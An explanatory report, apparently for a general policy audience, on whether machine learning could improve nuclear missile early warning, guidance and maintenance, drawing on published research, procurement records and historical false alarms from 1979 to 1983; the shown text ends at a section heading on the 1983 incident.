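# Machine learning in nuclear early warning, long-range missile guidance and nuclear maintenance

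## How do missile warning and guidance work today, and where could machine learning enter?

A state that relies on long-range nuclear missiles has three ongoing technical jobs. It watches for incoming missiles with an early warning system of satellites, radars, computers and crews. It aims its own missiles, which steer themselves using onboard instruments. It also maintains its weapons, many of which are older than the people who service them. Software has helped with this work for decades, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote. Machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from fitting it to data, is a newer possibility, and military planners and outside analysts now discuss what it could change.

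Early warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system that carries warnings to leaders and orders to forces. The American version is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that it contains about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a forecast that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to NC3: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing forces and managing forces. Managing forces includes maintenance. Guidance is not on the list because it happens inside the missile.

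### From ignition to impact

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 km. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides its flight into three phases. During boost, which lasts three to five minutes, the rocket engines burn and leave a bright exhaust plume. Midcourse begins when the last engine stops. The warhead then coasts through space along with debris such as spent stages and scraps of insulation, and possibly decoys. Midcourse lasts 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. Reentry begins at an altitude of about 100 km, where the air starts to slow the falling objects, and lasts less than a minute. The full 11,000 km flight from North Korea to Boston takes about 40 minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, puts the flight time between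 Russia and the United States at under 30 minutes.

A submarine can fire from much closer. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). The shorter flight mostly cuts the midcourse phase, when radars would confirm the attack and leaders would confer. A flatter path could shorten the flight further. The CIA (1982) considered whether Soviet submarines might use such paths to hit bombers and command posts before anyone could react. It found no evidence of a Soviet program to do so and thought the missiles would need extensive modification or a new design. By then, the United States had begun building radars in Massachusetts and California to watch the seas off its coasts. It later closed two south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, and Hays considers the resulting gap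 a weakness.

### Following the warning

American infrared satellites detect the first sign of a missile attack, the heat of the engines' exhaust plumes. They watch from geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, and from elongated orbits that cover the far north. The Star's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024) explains that the plume also provides information about the missile, because the exhaust's composition and temperature vary with the engine's fuel and design. Once the engines stop and the plume disappears, large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain track the coasting objects, and computers use the tracks to calculate where the warheads will land.

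In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer, set out a timeline of what would happen if Russia fired ICBMs at the United States. The timeline is not official, but it is the most detailed one publicly available.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the plume and sends the data to warning crews |
| 4 | Crews report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
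| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Radars detect the missiles in midcourse and crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses and proves their identity; the Pentagon sends the order |
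| 20–22 | Launch crews check that the order is genuine |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

Blair puts the boost phase at four to seven minutes, somewhat longer than the physicists do, but the difference has little effect on warning time because detection comes at the first minute. The crews have about three minutes to reach a first judgement. The president then has about seven minutes to decide whether to start a nuclear war, and radar confirmation arrives during that time. A submarine-launched missile with a fifteen-minute flight would land while the president was still deliberating.

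The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates a similarly short decision time by subtracting launch procedures from an incoming missile's flight time. These procedures take two minutes for American ICBMs and twelve for SLBMs, so a thirty-minute flight leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for everything else, including recognising the attack, explaining the options and considering them.

The main safeguard against error is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar. Infrared satellites detect heat, while radars detect echoes of their own radio pulses, so whatever fools one will rarely fool the other at the same time. When reflected sunlight set off a Soviet satellite alarm in 1983, for instance, there was no missile for radar to detect. If each kind of sensor raised a convincing false alarm on one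 day in a thousand (an invented figure), and the faults were independent, both would do so on the same day once in a million days, or about once in 2,700 years. This estimate depends on the faults being independent, and a fault in a computer that handles data from both sensors could corrupt both streams at once.

Public accounts differ on what the second sensor is needed for. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. In Blair's timeline, however, officers reach the president before the radars have detected anything, and Hays thinks satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president. Most likely, one sensor can start the process and the second is needed to treat the attack as confirmed. This fits the series of conferences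 Hays describes, in which the first assess the data, later ones coordinate a response as the evidence gets stronger, and the last oversee the sending of orders.

No arrangement of sensors gets rid of false alarms. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, by Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute (2026), summarises a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that splits warning into three tasks: detecting an event against background noise, deciding whether it threatens anyone, and notifying command centres. Operators can adjust the error rate of each task, but the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, commanders choose speed and accept more false reports, since each one only sends troops to a shelter for a few minutes. For an attack on the United States, the instruction requires warning to be both timely and unambiguous,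 and those two aims conflict.

### What a leader can do with the minutes

If a leader believes a warning of attack, they can launch missiles before the enemy's warheads land, which is called launch on warning. Hays distinguishes this from launching after the first explosions and from waiting until the whole attack is over before retaliating. The United States does not say which of the three it would do, and Hays describes the ambiguity as deliberate.

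The case for launching early is that silos cannot move and an opponent knows where they are, so an ICBM still in its silo when a warhead arrives may never be launched. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified records, the US Air Force of the late 1950s envisioned a force that could launch within minutes, and the Minuteman missile was designed around that idea. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* puts the launch sequence of a later model, the Minuteman II, at under five minutes, but nobody can recall an ICBM after launch.

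The alternative is to depend on a second strike, meaning retaliation with the weapons that survive a first attack. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) explain in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that if each side can do unacceptable damage after being hit, neither gains by hitting first. Submarines at sea are the hardest weapons to find, and in Blair's timeline they fire only after the first Russian warheads have exploded. A president who trusted them completely would not need to act on a warning, though orders would still have to reach the submarines after the command posts had come under attack. The value of an extra minute of warning, or of greater confidence in an alarm, therefore depends on how secure a state thinks its second strike is. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that the states most afraid of losing their second strike will be the most willing to accept risky automation.

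### What a guidance system does

Guidance gets the warhead to a chosen place. Instruments on board measure the missile's motion, a computer compares it with the path the missile needs, and the engines steer to correct the difference. When the missile has the right position, speed and direction, thrust ends and the warhead coasts the rest of the way. Guidance is therefore mostly finished within minutes of launch. Imperfect instruments or imperfect knowledge of the Earth's gravity can leave a small error at that point, which grows over thousands of kilometres of unpowered flight.

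### Rules, learning and language models

Early warning has used automation from the start. Hays traces it to SAGE, an air-defence network of the 1950s whose computers processed radar data on bombers, and to the first missile-warning radars, which filtered out clutter automatically because there was too much for human operators to handle. Satellites added automatic recognition of missile plumes in the 1970s. Today, according to Saltini and colleagues, software raises an alert when a heat signature or trajectory passes a preset threshold, then calculates where each missile is heading and how long it will take to arrive.

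Such software is rule-based, meaning that it follows "if this, then that" instructions written by experts. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, call this a kind of artificial intelligence, which is one reason why claims that AI has been in nuclear systems for decades are true but easy to misread. The main advantage of rules is that engineers can read them and, after a false alarm, find the line that caused it. However, as Horowitz and colleagues note, rule-based software performs poorly in situations that the rule-writers did not foresee.

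In machine learning, engineers collect labeled examples, such as sensor readings with and without a missile launch, instead of writing the rule themselves. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels. The model can pick up patterns too subtle for anyone to have written down, but it can also pick up accidental features of the examples. Once training ends, it will usually give the same answer to the same input, as a written rule does, but without a readable reason for the answer. Horowitz and colleagues add that an opponent can tamper with the training data or craft inputs that lead a neural network (the layered kind of model behind most recent progress) to a wrong answer with high confidence. In 2019 they judged the technique too immature to run nuclear operations without human control and expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt it late.

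Language models, the machine learning systems behind chatbots, are further removed from missile warning and guidance. They train mainly on text and mostly produce text, and being able to summarise reports or write software does not make a model good at telling a missile's plume from a sunlit cloud. Saltini and colleagues cite agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic have made with American nuclear weapons laboratories, among other signs, in judging it "highly likely" that advanced AI is already entering NC3. The agreements are weak evidence for that, because they cover research and risk assessment at laboratories, not the operation of warning centres.

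### Where machine learning could enter

The most discussed use of machine learning is detecting an attack. A learned model might distinguish launches from sunlight or space debris, or combine data from several sensors into one picture (sensor fusion). NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, already has a similar tool called Pathfinder, which draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, according to Mishra and Reiner. In guidance, learned software might help a missile correct its course. In maintenance, a model might learn from past failures to predict which part will break next. There is clear demand for such predictions because existing missiles must stay in service for years. Cortino and Murphy report that the Air Force plans to start replacing its Minuteman III missiles only in 2029, while the Navy is extending the life of its Trident II missiles to 2040.

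The same error rate would have very different consequences in maintenance and in missile warning. A technician who doubts a forecast about a pump can open the machine and look, while a warning officer with a doubtful alarm has about three minutes to assess it and cannot inspect the missile.

### What the public can know

Governments classify most of the details, so public knowledge comes from budgets, solicitations to contractors, testimony, unclassified research and informed inference, all of which have limits. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon asked for $3.5 billion for space-based missile warning and tracking in fiscal year 2026 and counted on another $9.4 billion from separate legislation, but budget figures do not show how the software produces its assessments. The 111-page instruction that Hayes analysed became public in 2018, seven years after it took effect,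 with passages blacked out, and newer orders may have replaced it.

Researchers fill gaps in the evidence with inferences, some of them generous. Saltini and colleagues, who acknowledge having "connected the dots", expect the next version of a Navy data link to include AI, although its manufacturer does not mention AI. They may be right, but researchers do not always distinguish such predictions from contracts or test results. Even less information is available about systems outside the United States. Saltini and colleagues write mainly that China's system is simpler and has less old hardware, which might make new software easier to install.

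## What can machine learning add to missile detection?

A missile launch appears in an infrared satellite's images as a few bright pixels. Software has to pick those pixels out of the background, link them across images into a track, identify what kind of object made it, compare the track with data from other sensors and show the result to a warning crew. Engineers could use a learned model for any one of these steps and written rules for the others, so saying that missile warning "uses AI" means little without specifying the step. Most public research concerns the first step.

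### From bright pixels to a warning

A distant object is hard to detect because it fills only a few pixels and has no clear shape or texture, according to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 1,000 papers. The simplest older methods estimate the background around each pixel and flag any pixel that is much brighter than the estimate. A later group of methods treats the image as a smooth, repetitive background plus a few isolated exceptions, and searches for targets among the exceptions. Neither approach needs training examples.

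A neural network learns from images in which people have marked the target pixels, then scores each pixel of a new image for how likely it is to belong to a target. Its claimed advantage is that it takes account of the surrounding scene. For example, a bright point at the edge of a sunlit cloud is more likely to be a false alarm than an equally bright point in a clear sky. *Deep Learning based Infrared Small Object Segmentation* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that each successive layer of a network summarises a larger area, so a target of a few pixels can fade into its surroundings. Much of the recent research is on ways to prevent this.

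A single bright spot is weak evidence, so the next step is tracking. Older trackers predict where a moving object should be in the next image and look for a spot near that position. A learned model can examine several images together and learn to tell real motion from flicker, which should help with objects too faint to stand out in any one image. Bouwmans and colleagues write that moving targets often require such multi-frame methods, although most published work deals with single images.

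Older software classifies an object by comparing its brightness and path with stored profiles of known missiles, while a learned classifier fits the comparison to labelled examples. Classification gets much harder in midcourse, when several objects may merge into one blob and the software has to estimate how many there are and where each one is. Training data is another obstacle. AFRL's *Fusion-based Target Recognition Systems*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory page on target recognition in general, notes that it is difficult to collect enough data from real sensors across many operating conditions. The laboratory supplements this data with synthetic data and scale models.

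Combining sensor data used to take a good deal of manual work; at NORAD, staff passed data between sites by telephone. Rule-based software can match detections that agree in time and place, and a learned model might also find weaker connections in data that crews never had time to examine. The claimed benefit is a fuller picture, but merging the sensors in one program may reduce the independence that makes dual phenomenology a safeguard.

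At the last step, rule-based software raises an alert. A learned system could also give each alert a confidence score and rank the alerts for the crew, which might save time. The score is useful only if it is accurate, meaning that about nine in ten alerts scored at 90% turn out to be real.

### Setting the threshold

A detector reports a missile when it gives an object a score above a threshold that someone has chosen. Suppose it scores a faint missile at 0.40 and a sunlit cloud at 0.45. With the threshold at 0.5 it reports neither, and with the threshold at 0.3 it reports both. No threshold catches the missile without also reporting the cloud. That requires a better detector, one that scores the missile above the cloud.

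Researchers show this trade-off by plotting the share of targets found against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves a detector along its curve, while improving the detector raises the whole curve. A claim that new software detects fainter missiles is hard to assess on its own, because lowering the threshold also lets a detector find fainter missiles, but with more false alarms.

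The right point on the curve depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A country could lose the missiles in its silos if the system misses an attack, and could start a nuclear war in response to a false alarm. The people who order and operate the system have to decide how to weigh these risks, because training cannot settle that. They have some flexibility, since the steps can have different thresholds. Engineers can let many doubtful pixels through at the first step and rely on tracking and classification to discard most of them.

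### Results on public images

Bouwmans and colleagues count 23 papers on detecting small infrared targets from 2017 and 320 from 2026. Neural networks account for about 64% of the methods they review, and at least 70% of the publications come from laboratories in China. Because armed forces keep their warning data secret, researchers mostly compare methods on public collections of infrared images.

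In *FSGNet*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) compared a new neural network with eight other learned methods and eight older ones on four of these collections. The two most relevant measures here are detection probability, the share of real targets that a method finds (defined over target pixels), and the false-alarm rate, the share of background pixels that it wrongly marks as target. The table compares their network with IPI, one of the stronger older methods, which separates a repetitive background from isolated exceptions.

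| Collection | Images | Targets found, IPI | Targets found, FSGNet | False pixels per million, IPI | False pixels per million, FSGNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUAA-SIRST | 427 | 85.55% | 96.58% | 11.47 | 21.95 |
| IRSTD-1K | 1,001 | 81.37% | 92.93% | 16.18 | 5.43 |
| NUDT-SIRST | 1,327 | 74.49% | 99.26% | 41.23 | 4.89 |
| SIRSTAUG | 9,070 | 76.26% | 98.76% | 43.41 | 14.36 |

The false-alarm figures appear to be in false pixels per million, the usual unit in this field. The paper's text gives them as percentages, but a few exceed 100.

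On three of the collections the network found more targets and marked fewer false pixels, so it was the better detector. The result on NUAA-SIRST is less clear. All nine learned methods found more targets there than IPI did, but all nine also marked more false pixels, and FSGNet marked nearly twice as many. Some of that apparent gain may come from a more permissive threshold. The learned methods also varied widely. RPCANet marked about 350 false pixels per million on SIRSTAUG, roughly eight times as many as IPI. An older method, RIPT, had a similarly high rate on NUDT-SIRST, where it found 92% of the targets but marked 344 false pixels per million.

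These results are far from showing that machine learning would work in missile warning. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each collection of images, adjusted its settings for that collection, and tested it on other images from the same collection. Their main comparison therefore does not show how well a model would perform with an unfamiliar sensor or background. Yang and colleagues consider this one of the field's three major challenges, along with weak signals and scarce training data. Bouwmans and colleagues add that the field has no single large, realistic collection covering the range of real conditions, and that no existing method handles all the main difficulties at once.

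Better detection of dim objects would probably add little to detecting an ICBM launch, because satellites already detect the missile's bright plume within about a minute. It could matter more for missiles with fainter plumes, and for weapons that glide and manoeuvre after their engines stop.

### How a tiny error rate becomes thousands of alarms

The images in the IRSTD-1K test measured 512 by 512 pixels, or 262,144 pixels in all, so a rate of 5.43 false pixels per million means about 1.4 false pixels per image on average. If a satellite took one image of that size every ten seconds (an invented rate), it would take 8,640 images a day, and the network would mark about 12,300 false pixels in them. IPI would mark about 36,600. To mark only one false pixel a day, a detector would need an error rate of about one in 2.3 billion, some 12,000 times lower than the network achieved.

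In theory, tracking removes most of these errors. A tracker might accept a spot only if another appears in the same five-by-five-pixel patch in each of the next two images. If false pixels fell at random, a given patch would have about a 0.014% chance of containing one in a given image, and the tracker would accept a false track about once every twelve years.

False spots in real images do not appear at random, though. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud can last through many images, and so can a faulty pixel in the sensor. Tracking is therefore good at removing random noise but much worse at removing persistent false spots, and the false alarms that remain tend to be those that look most like a missile. Warning crews need to know the false-alarm rate of the whole chain over months or years of operation, which tests on single images cannot provide.

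### The comparison with wildfires

Satellites that look for wildfires face a similar problem, and their operators publish more. American missile-warning satellites of the 1970s also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, according to Albon (2026) in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. Established fire-detection systems compare each pixel's heat with that of its surroundings, then apply written rules to reject likely false alarms, such as sunlight glinting off water.

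The German company OroraTech has put a machine-learning wildfire detector aboard nine satellites. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector, which uses a single infrared band and is meant to send an alert within ten minutes of a satellite passing over a fire. The team trained and tested its models on 839 scenes. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure for rare events. Fire made up 0.018% of the usable pixels in the training scenes, so a model that never reported a fire would have labelled more than 99.9% of those pixels correctly.

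They instead scored whole fires with the F1 score, which combines the share of fires the model detects with the share of its alerts that are real. The score runs from 0 to 1, and their best model reached 0.744. If the two shares were equal, that model would miss about a quarter of the fires, and about a quarter of its alerts would be false. The company's more conventional neural network reached 0.73, so the new training method improved the score only slightly.

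The older rule-based methods need several calibrated infrared bands, so none was given the same test. The closest comparison is a single scene that VIIRS, an established American sensor, also observed. Both systems reported the same 103 clusters of fire, VIIRS alone reported another 33, and the learned detector alone reported 3. Differences in timing and resolution may explain some of the disagreement, but the comparison gives no evidence that machine learning has made the older approach obsolete.

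The learned detector still mistakes glinting sunlight for fire. Rötzer and colleagues expect that more infrared bands, or information about the sun's angle, would help. Reflected sunlight also caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. A learned model still has this problem if a glint and a real target look alike in the data it receives.

OroraTech's task is easier than missile warning in some ways. All 839 scenes contained a confirmed fire, whereas missile-warning engineers can learn from test flights and space launches but have no data from nuclear attacks. The company could also choose the threshold with the best F1 score, which gives equal weight to missed fires and false alerts. That is reasonable when a false alert wastes a few hours of a fire crew's time.

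### What is fielded, in trial or only sought

Most of the public information about purchases comes from the United States.

| Project | Purpose | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE data processing | Turns satellite infrared data into missile warnings and tracks | Fielded at one squadron in September 2025; due at the main warning squadron by early 2027 |
| Processing for prototype Tracking Layer satellites | Warning and tracking from low orbit | In trial: a 2021 contract for a demonstration |
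| Pathfinder | Combines sensor data on North American airspace | In use in 2021; present status unclear |
| Low-cost missile-tracking sensors | Tell decoys from real missiles | Sought in February 2026 |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Combines sensor data and intelligence, then issues scored alerts | Sought in September 2026 |

FORGE, the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution, is the closest of these to nuclear early warning. It is the Space Force's new ground system for infrared warning satellites. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an officer on the program explains to Sodders that one reason for building it is that the United States plans large numbers of satellites in low and medium orbits, and the old ground system cannot handle all their data. Another officer describes matching a satellite detection with information from ground radar.

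Space Operations Command, the part of the Space Force that received the software, says it was accepted on September 23, 2025, at a base in Colorado. The contractor, SciTec (2025), advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says the system is now dramatically more sensitive and can detect "more and stealthier threats sooner". Space Systems Command, which bought the software, also reports faster detection and longer tracking, but its announcement does not mention machine learning. SciTec should know what is in its own product, so some learned component is probably in service. However, SciTec does not identify which steps use machine learning, and neither announcement gives a detection probability or a false-alarm rate. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the extra sensitivity comes from a better detector and how much from a lower detection threshold.

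According to Sodders, FORGE went first to a centre that deals with regional missile events. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which keeps the round-the-clock watch the country depends on, was to start using FORGE by early 2027.

SatNews (2025) reports that SciTec's latest FORGE contract is worth $259 million. In *Firefly's SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data*, Griffith (2026) reports that the company has since added another source of infrared data from geosynchronous orbit. Breaking Defense's *Firefly to buy SciTec with eye on Golden Dome* (2025) calls the FORGE program "sprawling, and troubled". It also mentions SciTec's contract to demonstrate data processing for the first prototype Tracking Layer satellites, which watch for missiles from low orbit.

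Albon reports that the Space Force retired the last two of its 1970s-era warning satellites in September 2026, before their next-generation successors had entered service. The new sensors will produce different images, so any machine-learning component will probably need new training data and tests.

Pathfinder is better known than FORGE but less closely connected with ballistic missiles. C4ISRNET's *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021) describes how Pathfinder applies machine learning to data from more than 300 sensors to help NORAD watch the airspace over North America. The article's main example is a gyrocopter, a very small aircraft that no single sensor system picked out before it landed near the US Capitol in 2015. When NORAD later ran that day's recorded data through Pathfinder, the aircraft was easy to find. The result is encouraging, but the staff knew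 what they were looking for, and the article does not give the number of false detections that appeared alongside the aircraft.

General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, told Defense Daily that about 98% of the data from its northern radars had not been analysed before and that Pathfinder could assess all of it. The head of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that helped develop the tool, said that it had saved minutes of the roughly twelve available to judge a possible attack through the airspace. GovernmentCIO Media presents it as a defence against cruise missiles, which fly like aircraft and can carry nuclear warheads. Mishra and Reiner list Pathfinder among the systems for detecting incoming nuclear weapons, but their source is the C4ISRNET article about airspace. Pathfinder is therefore weak evidence that machine learning helps to detect ICBMs.

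NORAD may no longer use Pathfinder. Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform* reports that US Northern Command, which shares its commander with NORAD, expected to finish moving in autumn 2024 to Palantir's Maven, which also combines data. The article does not mention Pathfinder.

The Defense Innovation Unit also issued the two requests in the table. In February 2026 it asked companies for sensors that could distinguish decoys from real missiles, and it hopes to demonstrate them in orbit within two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. Its September 2026 request is broader. The unit says existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" and fail to keep their models of threats up to date, according to Peck (2026) in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile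 threats*. It wants software that combines radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports, then produces alerts with confidence scores. The alerts could go to a human analyst or feed an automated process.

The proposed software must show its results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Companies must also demonstrate "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems, but Peck mentions no limit on the rate of false alarms.

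## What caused past false alarms, and would machine learning have prevented them?

Warning crews routinely judge doubtful signals, and the public hears about very few of them. The best official count covers 1979 and the first half of 1980, when a run of false alarms led the Senate Armed Services Committee to ask two senators to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of emergency conference call. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the main command posts examine a detection. A threat assessment conference brings in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would bring in the president, but nobody had ever called one by October 1980.

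In 1979 the officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences and 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first six months of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. These counts include more than false alarms, because some routine conferences only marked a change in a sensor's position or settings, and a possible threat could turn out to be a real missile on a test flight. Over those 18 months, crews had to rule out a threat to North America about once every four days.

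The count also leaves out false data from the warning system's own computers and communications equipment, the kind of error that caused the two largest American alarms of the period. NORAD officials thought such errors occurred two or three times a year, but they kept no records of them before June 1980. A better detector might reduce the errors that the official figures do include.

### Sorting the causes

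Four alarms in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference. The table sorts these and two later alarms in Moscow by main cause.

| Date | What the system reported | What had happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A submarine-launched missile off Oregon | Probably an old rocket body falling from orbit | Sensor misreading |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass Soviet attack | Test data reached live screens | Human or procedural error, perhaps with a computer fault |
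| 15 March 1980 | A missile that might hit North America | A Soviet training launch | Real launch misread |
| 3 June 1980 | Between 2 and 2,020 missiles | A chip corrupted outgoing messages | Hardware fault |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American ICBMs | Sunlight reflected off clouds | Sensor misreading |
| 25 January 1995 | A possible Trident missile | A Norwegian research rocket | Real launch misread |

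The October 1979 alarm came from one of three radars on the West Coast. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, joined the conference call about it and wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the radar had reported "with high confidence" that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Two days later, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979), he wrote that the cause was still unknown and that the radar's software should have been able to tell a falling object from a missile. Hart and Goldwater later blamed a rocket body falling from orbit. A learned classifier might have done better, since debris falls from orbit regularly and engineers could collect examples to train it.

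In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands. One missile's possible landing points included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). A model trained on earlier Soviet tests would probably have correctly classified the launch as routine, but it might also misclassify a real attack from a familiar test area as routine.

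### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not on board.

NORAD was testing its new computer system with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. Early press reports blamed someone at NORAD for loading the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. After four months of work, investigators could not reproduce the failure. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), left open whether the cause was "human error computer error or a combination of both". NORAD had earlier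 asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a separate $16 million test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo, attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), that officers had judged the attack false in under six minutes. SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD, and within a minute their officers noticed that the two sets of data did not match. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming SLBMs, but the radars were working normally and had detected none.

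Other accounts differ from Brown's. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown's memo is closer to the events, although he had an interest in reassuring the president. He also wrote that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received a preliminary warning of attack, not an order to raise their alert level, which may explain part of the disagreement.

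The most famous story about this alarm may actually describe one in June 1980. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Odom called a third time, a minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone the president, to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to 9 November, but PBS reports that the alarm that day started shortly before 9 a.m. Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980, which fits better because an alarm did begin that day in the middle of the night in Washington.

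A learned missile detector would not have prevented the November alarm, because the false data entered the system after the sensors. A learned model that assessed the whole attack might have made things worse. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display had all the signatures of an attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. Without data from real attacks, engineers would have to train such a model mostly on simulations similar to the one that caused the alarm, so the model could easily have given that one a high score.

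### A faulty chip, 1980

The next series of alarms began on 28 May 1980, when displays at SAC and the Pentagon's backup command centre showed 2,020 and 9,000 missiles for a few seconds. Nobody called a conference. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the much longer alarm of 3 June from declassified records, which sometimes conflict.

| Washington time | Event |
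|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows 2 SLBMs and, eighteen seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a missile |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 SLBMs |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
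| 2:49 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, at random and differently for each command post. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers could not see the error.

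The command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Why the alarm went on for 33 minutes is harder to explain. The senators write that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous" and thinks that neither conference should have taken place. In his view, officers kept following their checklists because the checklists had no entry for a display that the officers did not trust.

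The events of 6 June support him. NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and the false missiles appeared again. SAC again ordered crews to start their engines, and kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the missile display conference ended. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. SAC later told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data.

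The chip may not explain everything. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. Podvig adds that stray 2s do not account for the 9,000 missiles of 28 May or a display of 6 missiles on 6 June.

Officials also disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater write that the United States was "in no way" close to unleashing nuclear war. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators have the better case about a nuclear launch, which would have required many more decisions by senior people. GAO's concern is still reasonable, because a false number on a screen had twice led crews to start the engines of nuclear bombers. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of the same GAO testimony, reports that the false events had not stopped.

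Preventing a repeat of the 1980 alarms did not require machine learning, because ordinary written rules addressed the fault directly. NORAD added a program to check that each outgoing message matched the data used to produce it, and stopped using the attack format for line checks.

Machine learning might even have hidden the fault. Officers recognised that something had broken partly because the numbers kept jumping, and a program that combined the inputs into one smooth estimate of the attack could have removed that clue. Podvig argues that if a sophisticated AI program had produced the display, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the program reached its answer.

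### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

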